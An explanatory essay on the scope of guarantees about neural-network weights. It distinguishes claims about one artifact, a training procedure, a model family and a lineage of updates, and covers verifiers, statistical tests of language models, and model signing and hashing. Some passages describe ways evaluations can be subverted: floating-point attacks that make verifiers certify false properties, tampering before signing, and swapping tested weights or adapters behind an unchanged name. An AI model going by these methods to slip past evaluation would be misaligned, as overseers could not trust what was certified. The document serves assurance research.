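# Guarantees about one set of neural-network weights and guarantees about a training process or its descendants

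## Four things a guarantee about a neural network can cover

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training process repeatedly adjusts to fit data. A guarantee about a network is a claim, with some support, that the network has a stated property, such as never steering one aircraft towards another. The guarantee can cover one particular set of weights, the training process, a group of networks made by the same recipe, or every later model derived from the first. People say "the model is safe" in all four cases, but evidence for one kind of guarantee is often poor evidence for another.

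Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview is an example. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version with the same name finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

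With only ten attempts per version, a gap at least this wide would turn up about 37% of the time even if both had the same underlying chance of success (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Other evidence suggests that the newer version is stronger. It finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also pooled about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found the newer version well ahead. Epoch traced part of a public dispute to the versions' shared name. Some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scores from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Even if the gap on the first simulation were pure luck, the early version's 3 successes and the newer version's 6 would come from different sets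 of weights, so neither count measures "Claude Mythos Preview" in general.

### Weights, procedures and specifications

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a network as a graph of small operations that together compute one function from numbers to numbers. The shape of the graph is the architecture. The weights, which researchers write together as θ, are the constants inside the operations. Architecture and weights together fix the function. A network small enough to check by hand has one input x, one output and three weights:

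f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x) + b

ReLU is a common building block that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. With w = 2, v = −1 and b = 3, the network computes f(x) = 3 − ReLU(2x), for x from 0 to 1. The four kinds of claim have the same form for this network as for large language models, which have billions of weights.

A training procedure is the algorithm, data, settings and random choices that produce weights. A number called the seed determines the random choices, which usually include the starting values of the weights and the order of the data. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training, and each save is a checkpoint. An artifact is one fixed set of weights as stored, with the files needed to run it. The two versions of Mythos Preview are two checkpoints, so they are two artifacts.

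Weights can also change after the main training ends. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, which saves memory. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists both among the changes a provider can make to a model already in service. It distinguishes a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which names a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which names one unchanging artifact.

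A specification, written φ, is a precisely stated property that a model either has or lacks. Albarghouthi builds one from a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The toy network's specification is that f(x) is above 0 for every x between 0 and 1. A single input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is a counterexample, which disproves the claim. Albarghouthi's realistic example is a network that steers an aircraft away from others by choosing the action with the lowest score. Its specification is that if the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and slow, while the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500.

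No specification of this sort captures everything people want. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so verifiers choose particular properties that they can define. "Harmless" is at least as hard to define as "cat", so researchers who test language models measure something countable instead, such as the share of a fixed list of unsafe requests that the model fulfils.

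In the toy network, with v fixed at −1 and b at 3, f falls in a straight line from 3 at x = 0 to 3 − w at x = 1 if w is positive, and stays at 3 if w is zero or negative. So the specification holds exactly when w is below 3. With w = 2.8, the network meets the specification, and its lowest output is 0.2. But quantizing to a format that stores only whole numbers changes w to 3, which lowers f(1) to 0 and violates the specification.

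### The four claims

| What the claim covers | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| One artifact | φ(θ) | These weights have the property. |
| A training procedure A | Pr[φ(A(R))] ≥ 1 − δ | Over the random choices R, a run produces weights with the property with probability at least 1 − δ. |
| A model family C | for every c in C: Pr[φ(A_c(R))] ≥ 1 − δ | The same bound holds for every size and dataset in the family. |
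| A lineage | φ(θ') for every θ' in U(θ) | Every set of weights that permitted updates can reach from θ has the property. |

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished the artifact from the procedure because much research on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, rested on a single published checkpoint. They argued that such research establishes something about that checkpoint but may not hold for the recipe in general. So they trained 25 new models with nearly the original recipe, varying only the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data, and developed a way to estimate average performance across seeds. An average is weaker than the probability in the table, because a recipe with an excellent average can still produce a bad model one time in twenty.

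A claim about a training procedure also has to state what varies. A procedure that gives consistent results across random seeds may not do so across datasets, and a bound on one kind of variation does not cover the other. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) write their guarantee as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a is the learning algorithm, D is the training data, which is the source of randomness, and g is a measure of bad behaviour that the user picks. In one experiment they predicted university grades from entrance exams, using records of 43,303 students, and designed the algorithm so that with roughly 95% probability its average errors for men and for women would differ by no more than 0.05. They say explicitly that a constraint of this form determines which algorithms are acceptable, not which individual solutions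 θ are. Differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the outcome of training, is also a property of procedures.

Members of a model family share a training recipe but differ in size, data or seed, and no member has to descend from another. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released a family of language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints per run. When a family is complete, as this one is, someone could check every member, so a claim about the family amounts to one artifact claim per member. The probability in the table applies to members that nobody has trained yet.

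A lineage is a checkpoint and all its descendants under a stated update class, which is the set of changes the guarantee covers. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write an update as θ' = θ + u and look for a connected region of weight settings around θ in which every point meets the requirement. If an update method always keeps the weights inside that region, the updated model meets the requirement, whatever data went into the update. Their δ is an upper limit on a badness score, not the failure probability above. They also note the trivial case of a region that contains only θ. A lineage claim over that region is true of any θ that meets the requirement but permits no change, so the value of a lineage claim depends mostly on how wide its update class is.

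The definition of the update class must also state whether its limit applies to each update or to the total change. Suppose each update may move w by at most 0.5. One update takes the toy network to w = 2.5 at worst, and f stays at 0.5 or above. A second can take it to w = 3, where f(1) = 0 and the specification fails. If the limit of 0.5 applies instead to the total distance from the original weights, the specification holds after any number of updates.

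### Which claims imply which

An artifact claim does not imply a procedure claim. Suppose a procedure sets v = −1 and b = 3, then tosses a coin to choose between w = 2 and w = 4. A run that yields w = 2 produces an artifact that meets the specification, but half of all runs yield w = 4, which violates it because f(1) = −1.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models five times each, changing only the random seed. They then gave each copy 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model from Meta after four passes through the data, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Under a specification that capped the share at 0.75, one copy would pass and the other would fail. Some of that gap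 may come from the testing rather than the training, because the models sampled their answers at random, and Fraser and colleagues found that repeated tests of a single model also gave different results.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) removes that second source of noise. Its experiment kept the data, settings and test fixed, had the model always choose its most likely next word, and changed only the seed. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance behind the error bars that researchers usually report. If that holds more widely, many published comparisons of training recipes are less certain than they look.

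Even within one run, results can depend on which checkpoint is evaluated. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports twelve comparisons of training with and without an extra early stage, scored once on a single late checkpoint and once on an average over several. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, six of the twelve differences changed sign between the two scoring methods, including an apparent gain of 2.93 points that became a loss of 0.28. None changed sign on the average over ordinary tasks. A single checkpoint is therefore a fair guide to the training recipe for some properties but close to useless for others.

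A procedure claim also does not imply an artifact claim. If we change the coin toss so that the procedure picks w = 2 in 99 runs out of 100 and w = 4 in the remaining one, the procedure claim with δ = 0.01 becomes true. But someone may still have the file with w = 4, and that file fails however rarely the procedure produces it. Setting δ to 0 would let someone infer the artifact claim from the procedure claim, but only if they know that the file came from that procedure.

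The PolyPythias training runs include two examples of an unlucky draw. Van der Wal and colleagues found that most runs of a given size scored alike, but two of the fifty were outliers, both with 410 million weights and sudden spikes in training error. A guarantee about the recipes for smaller models would have given no indication of them. A family claim implies the procedure claim for each recipe in the family, but the reverse does not hold. Runs with similar scores also often disagreed on individual multiple-choice answers. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A specification about particular inputs could therefore easily hold for one seed and fail for another with the same accuracy.

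A lineage claim implies the artifact claim for its starting point, since making no change is a permitted update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues likewise conclude from their own definition that no safe update method can exist unless the initial weights are already satisfactory. The converse is false. The toy network meets its specification at w = 2, but if updates may move w by as much as 1.5, an update can reach w = 3.5, where f(1) = −0.5 violates it. Fraser and colleagues saw this with real models. In every case they tried, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with the safety-related questions removed, substantially raised the share of unsafe requests the models fulfilled.

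A lineage claim also does not cover a new run of the original training recipe. A run with a new seed starts from different weights and will generally end at weights that no permitted update of θ could reach.

### Proof, test and signed record

Any of the four claims can rest on a mathematical proof or a statistical test, and either may come with a signed record. The three are easy to confuse, partly because a document marked "verified" can contain any of them.

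The argument that f never drops below 1 when w = 2 is a proof. It covers infinitely many inputs at once, and verification software can do comparable work for larger networks. A test checks only a sample of inputs. If w were 3.001, the specification would fail only for x above about 0.9997, and a test of 1,000 random inputs would miss every failure about 72% of the time. If all 1,000 inputs pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of inputs fail, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Behavioural guarantees for large language models are mostly statistical, like this one. The AI Security Institute's 6 out of 10 and Fraser and colleagues' 0.73 are both test results.

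A claim that includes a probability may or may not be proved. Thomas and colleagues derive bounds on the chance that an algorithm returns a bad solution, and when they use Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of random samples, the bound is proved. A guarantee can also combine proof with measurement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove their bound for every weight setting in a region, but they measure accuracy on a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

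A signed record shows who stated what about which file. It may contain a test score, a laboratory's signature and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file that in practice changes whenever any bit of the file changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) divides a safety claim into two parts. The substantive part is that some configuration had the property when somebody evaluated it. The referential part is that the system a person now reaches under the same name is that configuration. Hashes and version numbers support the referential part but do not make a system secure.

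The referential part often fails on its own. In April 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more flattering, and reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same, so, as Ristea and Mavroudis observe, anyone who had tested GPT-4o the week before could not tell whether the results held for the changed version. Abraham and Bucknall later reviewed the public documentation of nine providers and found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the model in service is the one in the published evaluation.

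*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends reusing task definitions and scoring procedures after a model's weights are updated, but gathering new evidence about its outputs whenever the change is material. Laws and developers' policies have their own rules for when a changed model counts as a new one. In the Mythos case, a hash published beside each score would have shown immediately that the April and May results came from different files, but not whether the jump from 3 to 6 was due to luck.

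## Proving a property of one fixed set of weights

A neural network verifier is a program that reads a network's weights and a specification, then tries to prove that the specification holds for every allowed input. The simplest verifiers start from the range of allowed inputs and compute, one operation at a time, an interval that contains every value the operation can produce.

For the toy network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(2x), with x from 0 to 1, the whole proof takes five lines:

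1. x lies in [0, 1].
2. 2x lies in [0, 2].
3. ReLU(2x) lies in [0, 2].
4. −ReLU(2x) lies in [−2, 0].
5. 3 − ReLU(2x) lies in [1, 3].

The specification asks only for outputs above 0, so it holds with a margin of 1.

Suppose fine-tuning then changes w from 2 to 3.2. Now f(1) = 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, and the specification fails. The old proof is still correct for the old network, but it does not apply to the new one, because line 2 multiplies by the old weight and lines 3 to 5 depend on line 2. With the new weight, line 2 gives [0, 3.2] and line 5 gives [−0.2, 3], which includes forbidden outputs. A change to v would invalidate line 4, and a change to b would invalidate line 5. Proofs for larger networks are longer but depend on the weights in the same way. A verifier's result therefore covers only the weights it checked, unless the calculation uses ranges of weights as well as ranges of inputs.

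### Tightening the bounds

Interval bounds are sound, meaning the true output never falls outside them. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that methods of this kind must compute, at each layer, a shape that contains every output the layer can produce. If the final shape meets the specification, so does the network. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the shape may be much larger than the set of true outputs.

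A network with two hidden neurons shows how that happens:

g(x) = 1.8 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)

For x from 0 to 1, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so g(x) = 1.8 − x, which is at least 0.8. Interval arithmetic puts the first hidden value in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 2], then combines the worst cases to get a lower bound of 1.8 + 0 − 2 = −0.2. Reaching that bound would require x to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both values depend on the same x.

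Zonotopes keep that record by writing every value as a formula in shared terms that range from −1 to 1. Here x becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε, the hidden values become 0.5 + 0.5ε and 1 + ε, and the output becomes 1.3 − 0.5ε, which gives the exact range, [0.8, 1.8]. Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, but they lose precision at a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, because a shape with straight sides then has to enclose a bent line.

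Branch-and-bound recovers lost precision by splitting the problem into smaller ones. If we split the input range of g in half, plain intervals give a lower bound of 1.8 + 0 − 1 = 0.8 for x in [0, 0.5] and 1.8 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.3 for x in [0.5, 1]. Both are above 0, so the specification holds on the whole range. Halving every input is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, so verifiers for large networks usually split on neurons. One branch assumes that a ReLU's input is negative and the other that it is positive, so the ReLU is linear in each branch. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network is linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, gives an exact answer.

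A verifier that works this way is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always returns true or false if given enough time. The developers of the verifier PyRAT define the term this way in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Reaching an answer can take a very long time, because fifty undecided neurons allow 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, more than a quadrillion.

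### Why exact verification is hard

Clever splitting avoids most of those combinations in practice, but nobody knows a method that avoids them in every case, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly for every list.

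A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem by representing true as 1, false as 0 and "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause whose three parts have values a, b and c, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if any is true. The network outputs 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so its output reaches 1 only when every clause is true. A few more neurons exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. So a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem. Conversely, linear programming can quickly check a guess about which neurons are on in a counterexample. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete.

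This describes the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest that included 100 networks encoding random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

Verification can also be practical for one set of weights but not for another that computes the same function. The contest included networks from ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons without changing the function it computes.

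### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 contest compared 13 verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Its main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with straight-line bounds on each neuron. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions concerned tiny text classifiers that it solved completely, and without those its share falls to 91%. Its results on six of the 24 sets of questions show how much the difficulty varies:

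| Networks | Weights per network | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | about 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
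| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks are ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks and the source of the 55,947-foot specification described earlier. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within the time limit. Researchers check the same four properties on each network. One property holds for some of the 45 and fails for others, so even within this family, a proof about one network doesn't show that the property holds for the rest.

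A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16 but only 123 of 200 for the vision transformers, even though VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel change, which makes them much easier to prove. The transformers use attention, whose multiplications and exponentials are harder to bound than ReLUs. They were also deliberately small, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on a ten-category image task. The 62% success rate would have been higher if the benchmark's designers had not already removed the easy properties.

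Most of the image questions are about local robustness, meaning whether the classifier gives the right answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof covers infinitely many images, but they are all close to one photograph, so it doesn't cover new photographs in general. For one classifier, trained specifically to make verification easier, Ladner and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The second figure means that for about two thirds of the test images, there is a proof that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel can produce a wrong answer.

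The proofs for the chatbot filters have a different gap. They cover the small classifier but not the separate language model that converts each sentence into the list of 30 numbers the classifier takes as input.

One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits the problem, as branch-and-bound does. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The lack of splitting probably explains much of the gap in proofs, though some of it comes from weaker hardware and networks SuperSimple could not handle.

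### Trusting the verifier

A bug in a verifier's code can make its proofs wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate, a new tool, made 955 of these errors, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Even the winner made one error, on a set of networks in which the designers had hidden counterexamples to expose false proofs.

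False proofs are hard to detect when no counterexamples are known. The verifier ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, in about a second each. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had screened out images with known counterexamples, so the organisers had almost no way to catch a false claim. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the results table counts 204 of them alongside real proofs.

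The runner-up, Vibecheck, offers some reassurance. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. I would still hesitate to rely on that record, because the correct answers are mostly unknown.

A more reliable remedy, and the organisers' long-term aim, is for each tool to output its full proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

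### Real numbers and floating-point programs

A correct verifier can still prove a property of something other than the network that actually runs. The five-line proof above uses real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, because 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷. Subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1.

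The toy network's margin of 1 is far larger than any rounding error, so its proof is safe in practice. Rounding is most dangerous when the margin is tiny or when someone has designed the network to exploit it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that choosing particular inputs or making small changes to a network could make verifiers certify something false. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A sum like the one above could trigger such a change.

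Szász and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing two kinds of soundness. A verifier that computes in floating point can correctly bound the network's exact real-number output and still fail to bound what the deployed program returns. They argue that bounding the deployed program's output takes much more computation. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks, which can avoid floating-point arithmetic altogether, but the proof would then have to be about the quantized weights instead of the originals.

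The contest organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of the question by a small tolerance, so two tools could reach opposite verdicts on a property and both be right. Since 2026 a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output does so only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to overturn another tool's proof. They run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline verdicts could change on another version.

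### Proofs about small transformers

Large language models are transformers, so the most relevant proofs are about small transformers. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied one-layer models that receive K numbers and return the largest. Running such a model on every possible input proves its accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with K. To find proofs that need less computation, they turned to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network's weights implement.

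*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program V(θ, E) that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a lower bound on accuracy. A good explanation lets the program skip most of the cases, but the program must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that these omitted parts, which look like noise and have no structure to exploit, compound from one step to the next and weaken the bound. They regard this as a key obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

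Because θ is an input to the program, researchers can reuse the program on new weights, but they have to run it again and may get a worse bound. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did this for small networks that learn a kind of abstract multiplication. An explanation from earlier work gave bounds too weak to be informative, while their own gave useful bounds for a majority of the trained networks. The same explanation and program can therefore support a useful guarantee for one training run but not for another.

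Later work has mostly proved narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task, and proves that each circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on a stated set of inputs, and explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) surveys this work and concludes that the accuracy proofs and circuit proofs are still limited to small models.

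Two 2026 projects applied verification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. One of them, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), examined sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to represent a layer's activity as a short list of readable features. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far this representation can differ from the actual activity when synonyms replace words in a sentence. But existing verifiers cannot track a set of inputs through the whole model, so they built a new set at each layer. As a result, the separate proofs do not combine into a proof about GPT-2's output.

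In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine which words influence which others. Earlier research had put two heads in GPT-2's first layer in the same category. Zhang and colleagues proved that one of them keeps its main target under tiny changes to the input on all 60 test sentences, but their method could prove this for the other on only one sentence. For deeper layers and the model's final output, they estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 trials, which is encouraging, but these results are not proofs because they depend on a sampled estimate.

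The changes they allow are also very small, typically 3–7% of the distance to the nearest substitution of one token (a word or word fragment) for another. A region that small contains no other sentence, so even a full proof would not cover a rephrased question.

### What a test of a language model supports

No comparable proof exists for the behaviour of a current large language model, so developers and governments test a fixed checkpoint instead. These tests often have large sampling error. The AI Security Institute's 6 successes in 10 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the underlying success rate. Larger tests narrow the interval, but it can still be too wide to support a decision. If Fraser and colleagues' 440 unsafe requests are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the copy that scored 73% is about 69% to 77%, which is too wide to show that the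 copy meets a cap of 75%.

A successful test supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that these weights fail on at most a share p of requests drawn from the test distribution, under the serving settings and grader used in the test. Different serving settings can change the answers, and a grader that misses failures makes p too low. Near-copies of one request provide less evidence than the same number of independent requests.

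The distribution matters most when users are trying to cause a failure, because they choose their requests rather than drawing them at random. Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. GPT-2 is old and weak, so newer models may do better, but passing a test with one wording doesn't prove that a model would pass with similar wordings.

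Reporting only the best of several checkpoints can also make the stated confidence level wrong. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints and publishes the best result with an ordinary 95% bound. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is wrong, and the best-looking result is more likely than the others to have a wrong bound. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint first and then testing it on fresh requests.

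Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many requests. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one request in a million, a tester needs about 3 million independent requests without a failure. Even then, the tester has no limit on how far the weights can safely change, such as the limit of 3 on w in the toy network.

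## Hashes and signatures: tying a claim to exact files

A proof or test result for one set of weights is only useful to people who can tell whether they have those weights. A hash lets them check without access to the original copy. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Flipping one bit of the file changes about half of those 256 bits, so two people can check whether their files match by comparing the 64 characters.

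### From weight files to a signed claim

A language model usually comes as a folder of files. Weight files are often tens of gigabytes, according to *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a guide to signing models from the software company Red Hat. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recommends splitting weight files into pieces of about 20 gigabytes. The folder also holds a configuration file, which describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the network takes as input.

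The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a format for signing such folders. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of its software library in April 2025. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the format itself. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

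1. The software computes a hash, typically SHA-256, of every file in the folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path beside its hash.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make it.
4. Under the default signing method, the software also records the signature in a public log.
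5. Before loading the model, a user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

Red Hat's guide demonstrates these steps on a small IBM language model. Verification succeeds at first but fails after the configuration file is deleted, even though the weights are unchanged.

The manifest shows which of a model's files belong together. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. A single hash of the whole folder would also prevent this, but users would have to download and hash every file even if they needed only some. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that sites often store one model in several file formats. With a manifest, users can check only the files they load.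 CoSAI recommends doing so immediately before loading, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check.

Some companies already work this way. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

### What the signature depends on

The scheme would fail if someone could find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. An attacker who wants to replace a published model has to match one particular hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest developer has an easier task, because they could generate many variants of a safe model and a dangerous one until some safe variant had the same hash as some dangerous one, then submit the safe variant for testing and release the dangerous one. That takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would keep a billion computers, each trying a billion hashes per second, busy for roughly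 ten trillion years. The scheme is therefore much more likely to fail in some other way.

Private keys are a weaker point, because anyone who steals one can sign a malicious model in the developer's name. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 exposed a different weakness, although CoSAI cites it as an example of a leaked key. The intruders altered SolarWinds' software while the company was building it, and the company then signed the result with its own key. A developer could sign tampered weights in the same way. Signing as soon as possible after training, as CoSAI advises, leaves less time for tampering, but it cannot help if the tampering happened before signing.

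The default signing method avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties the signature to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so a thief has little to steal. But anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

The public log helps to expose that kind of misuse, because a company can search it for signatures that its staff never authorised. But the log doesn't block any signatures, so someone at the company has to be watching it. Sigstore, the open-source project behind the log, overstates the protection when it suggests that a rogue insider "cannot" release a model in the company's name because of the log.

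Users also have to decide in advance whose signature they will accept. The verification command requires the expected signer's account, because an attacker can easily produce a valid signature from their own.

### What a valid signature shows

If these assumptions hold, a valid signature shows that the files are identical to those a particular account signed. It doesn't show whether the model is safe or how the developer trained it. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

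Signers can attach further claims. CoSAI describes three forms: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. All three end with "as attested by identity A". A user can check the first by recomputing the hash but has to trust A for the other two. Someone could sign the failing toy network (w = 3.2) and attach the claim that its output is always above 0, and the signature would still be valid.

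A signed false claim is still more useful than an unsigned one. The signer cannot plausibly deny having made it, and users who discover the error can stop trusting that signer.

### One function, many hashes

Two files can have different hashes even though their networks behave identically. In the toy network, f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x) + b, doubling w and halving v does not change the output. With w = 4 and v = −0.5, the network computes 3 − 0.5 · ReLU(4x), which equals the original 3 − ReLU(2x). The new file has a different hash because it stores different numbers.

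The same rescaling works with any positive factor. A factor of 2 leaves the outputs unchanged even in floating-point arithmetic, because computers can double and halve these numbers exactly. A factor of 3 would make v = −1/3, which has no exact binary form, so the two networks' outputs could differ in their last digits.

The neurons in a layer can also swap places if their connections move with them. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, all of which compute the same function in exact arithmetic. Even saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing the weights in a fixed order instead of hashing the files. That hash would stay the same across file formats, but rescaling or reordering the neurons would still change it.

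The proof that f never falls below 1 also applies to the rescaled network, since it computes the same function. But a guarantee about future updates may hold for one network and not the other. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that updates can move w by up to 1.5 and cannot change v. The original network can then break the specification. The rescaled network can reach at most w = 5.5, where f(1) = 3 − 2.75 = 0.25, so it still meets the specification. The two networks should therefore have different hashes when the claim is about lineage, because the same updates can affect them differently.

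In principle, a verifier could replace the hash with a test of whether two networks compute the same function, by trying to prove that the difference between their outputs is always 0. That is an ordinary verification problem, so it is infeasible for large language models. A hash that is too strict mostly wastes time, because someone repeats a test they could have skipped. A change in behaviour that leaves the hash the same is more dangerous.

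### One hash, many behaviours

A hash of the weights doesn't cover what happens to inputs before they reach the network. Suppose a server adds 0.5 to every input of the toy network. The file still contains w = 2, but when a user sends x = 1, the network receives 1.5 and returns 0, which violates the specification. System prompts, the instructions that a provider places before each user's message, also change the network's input without changing its weights.

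A hash of the main model file also doesn't cover adapters, which are small files of extra weights that a server combines with the main model as it runs. An adapter that added 1.2 to w would turn the toy network into the failing version with w = 3.2, but the original file's hash would stay the same.

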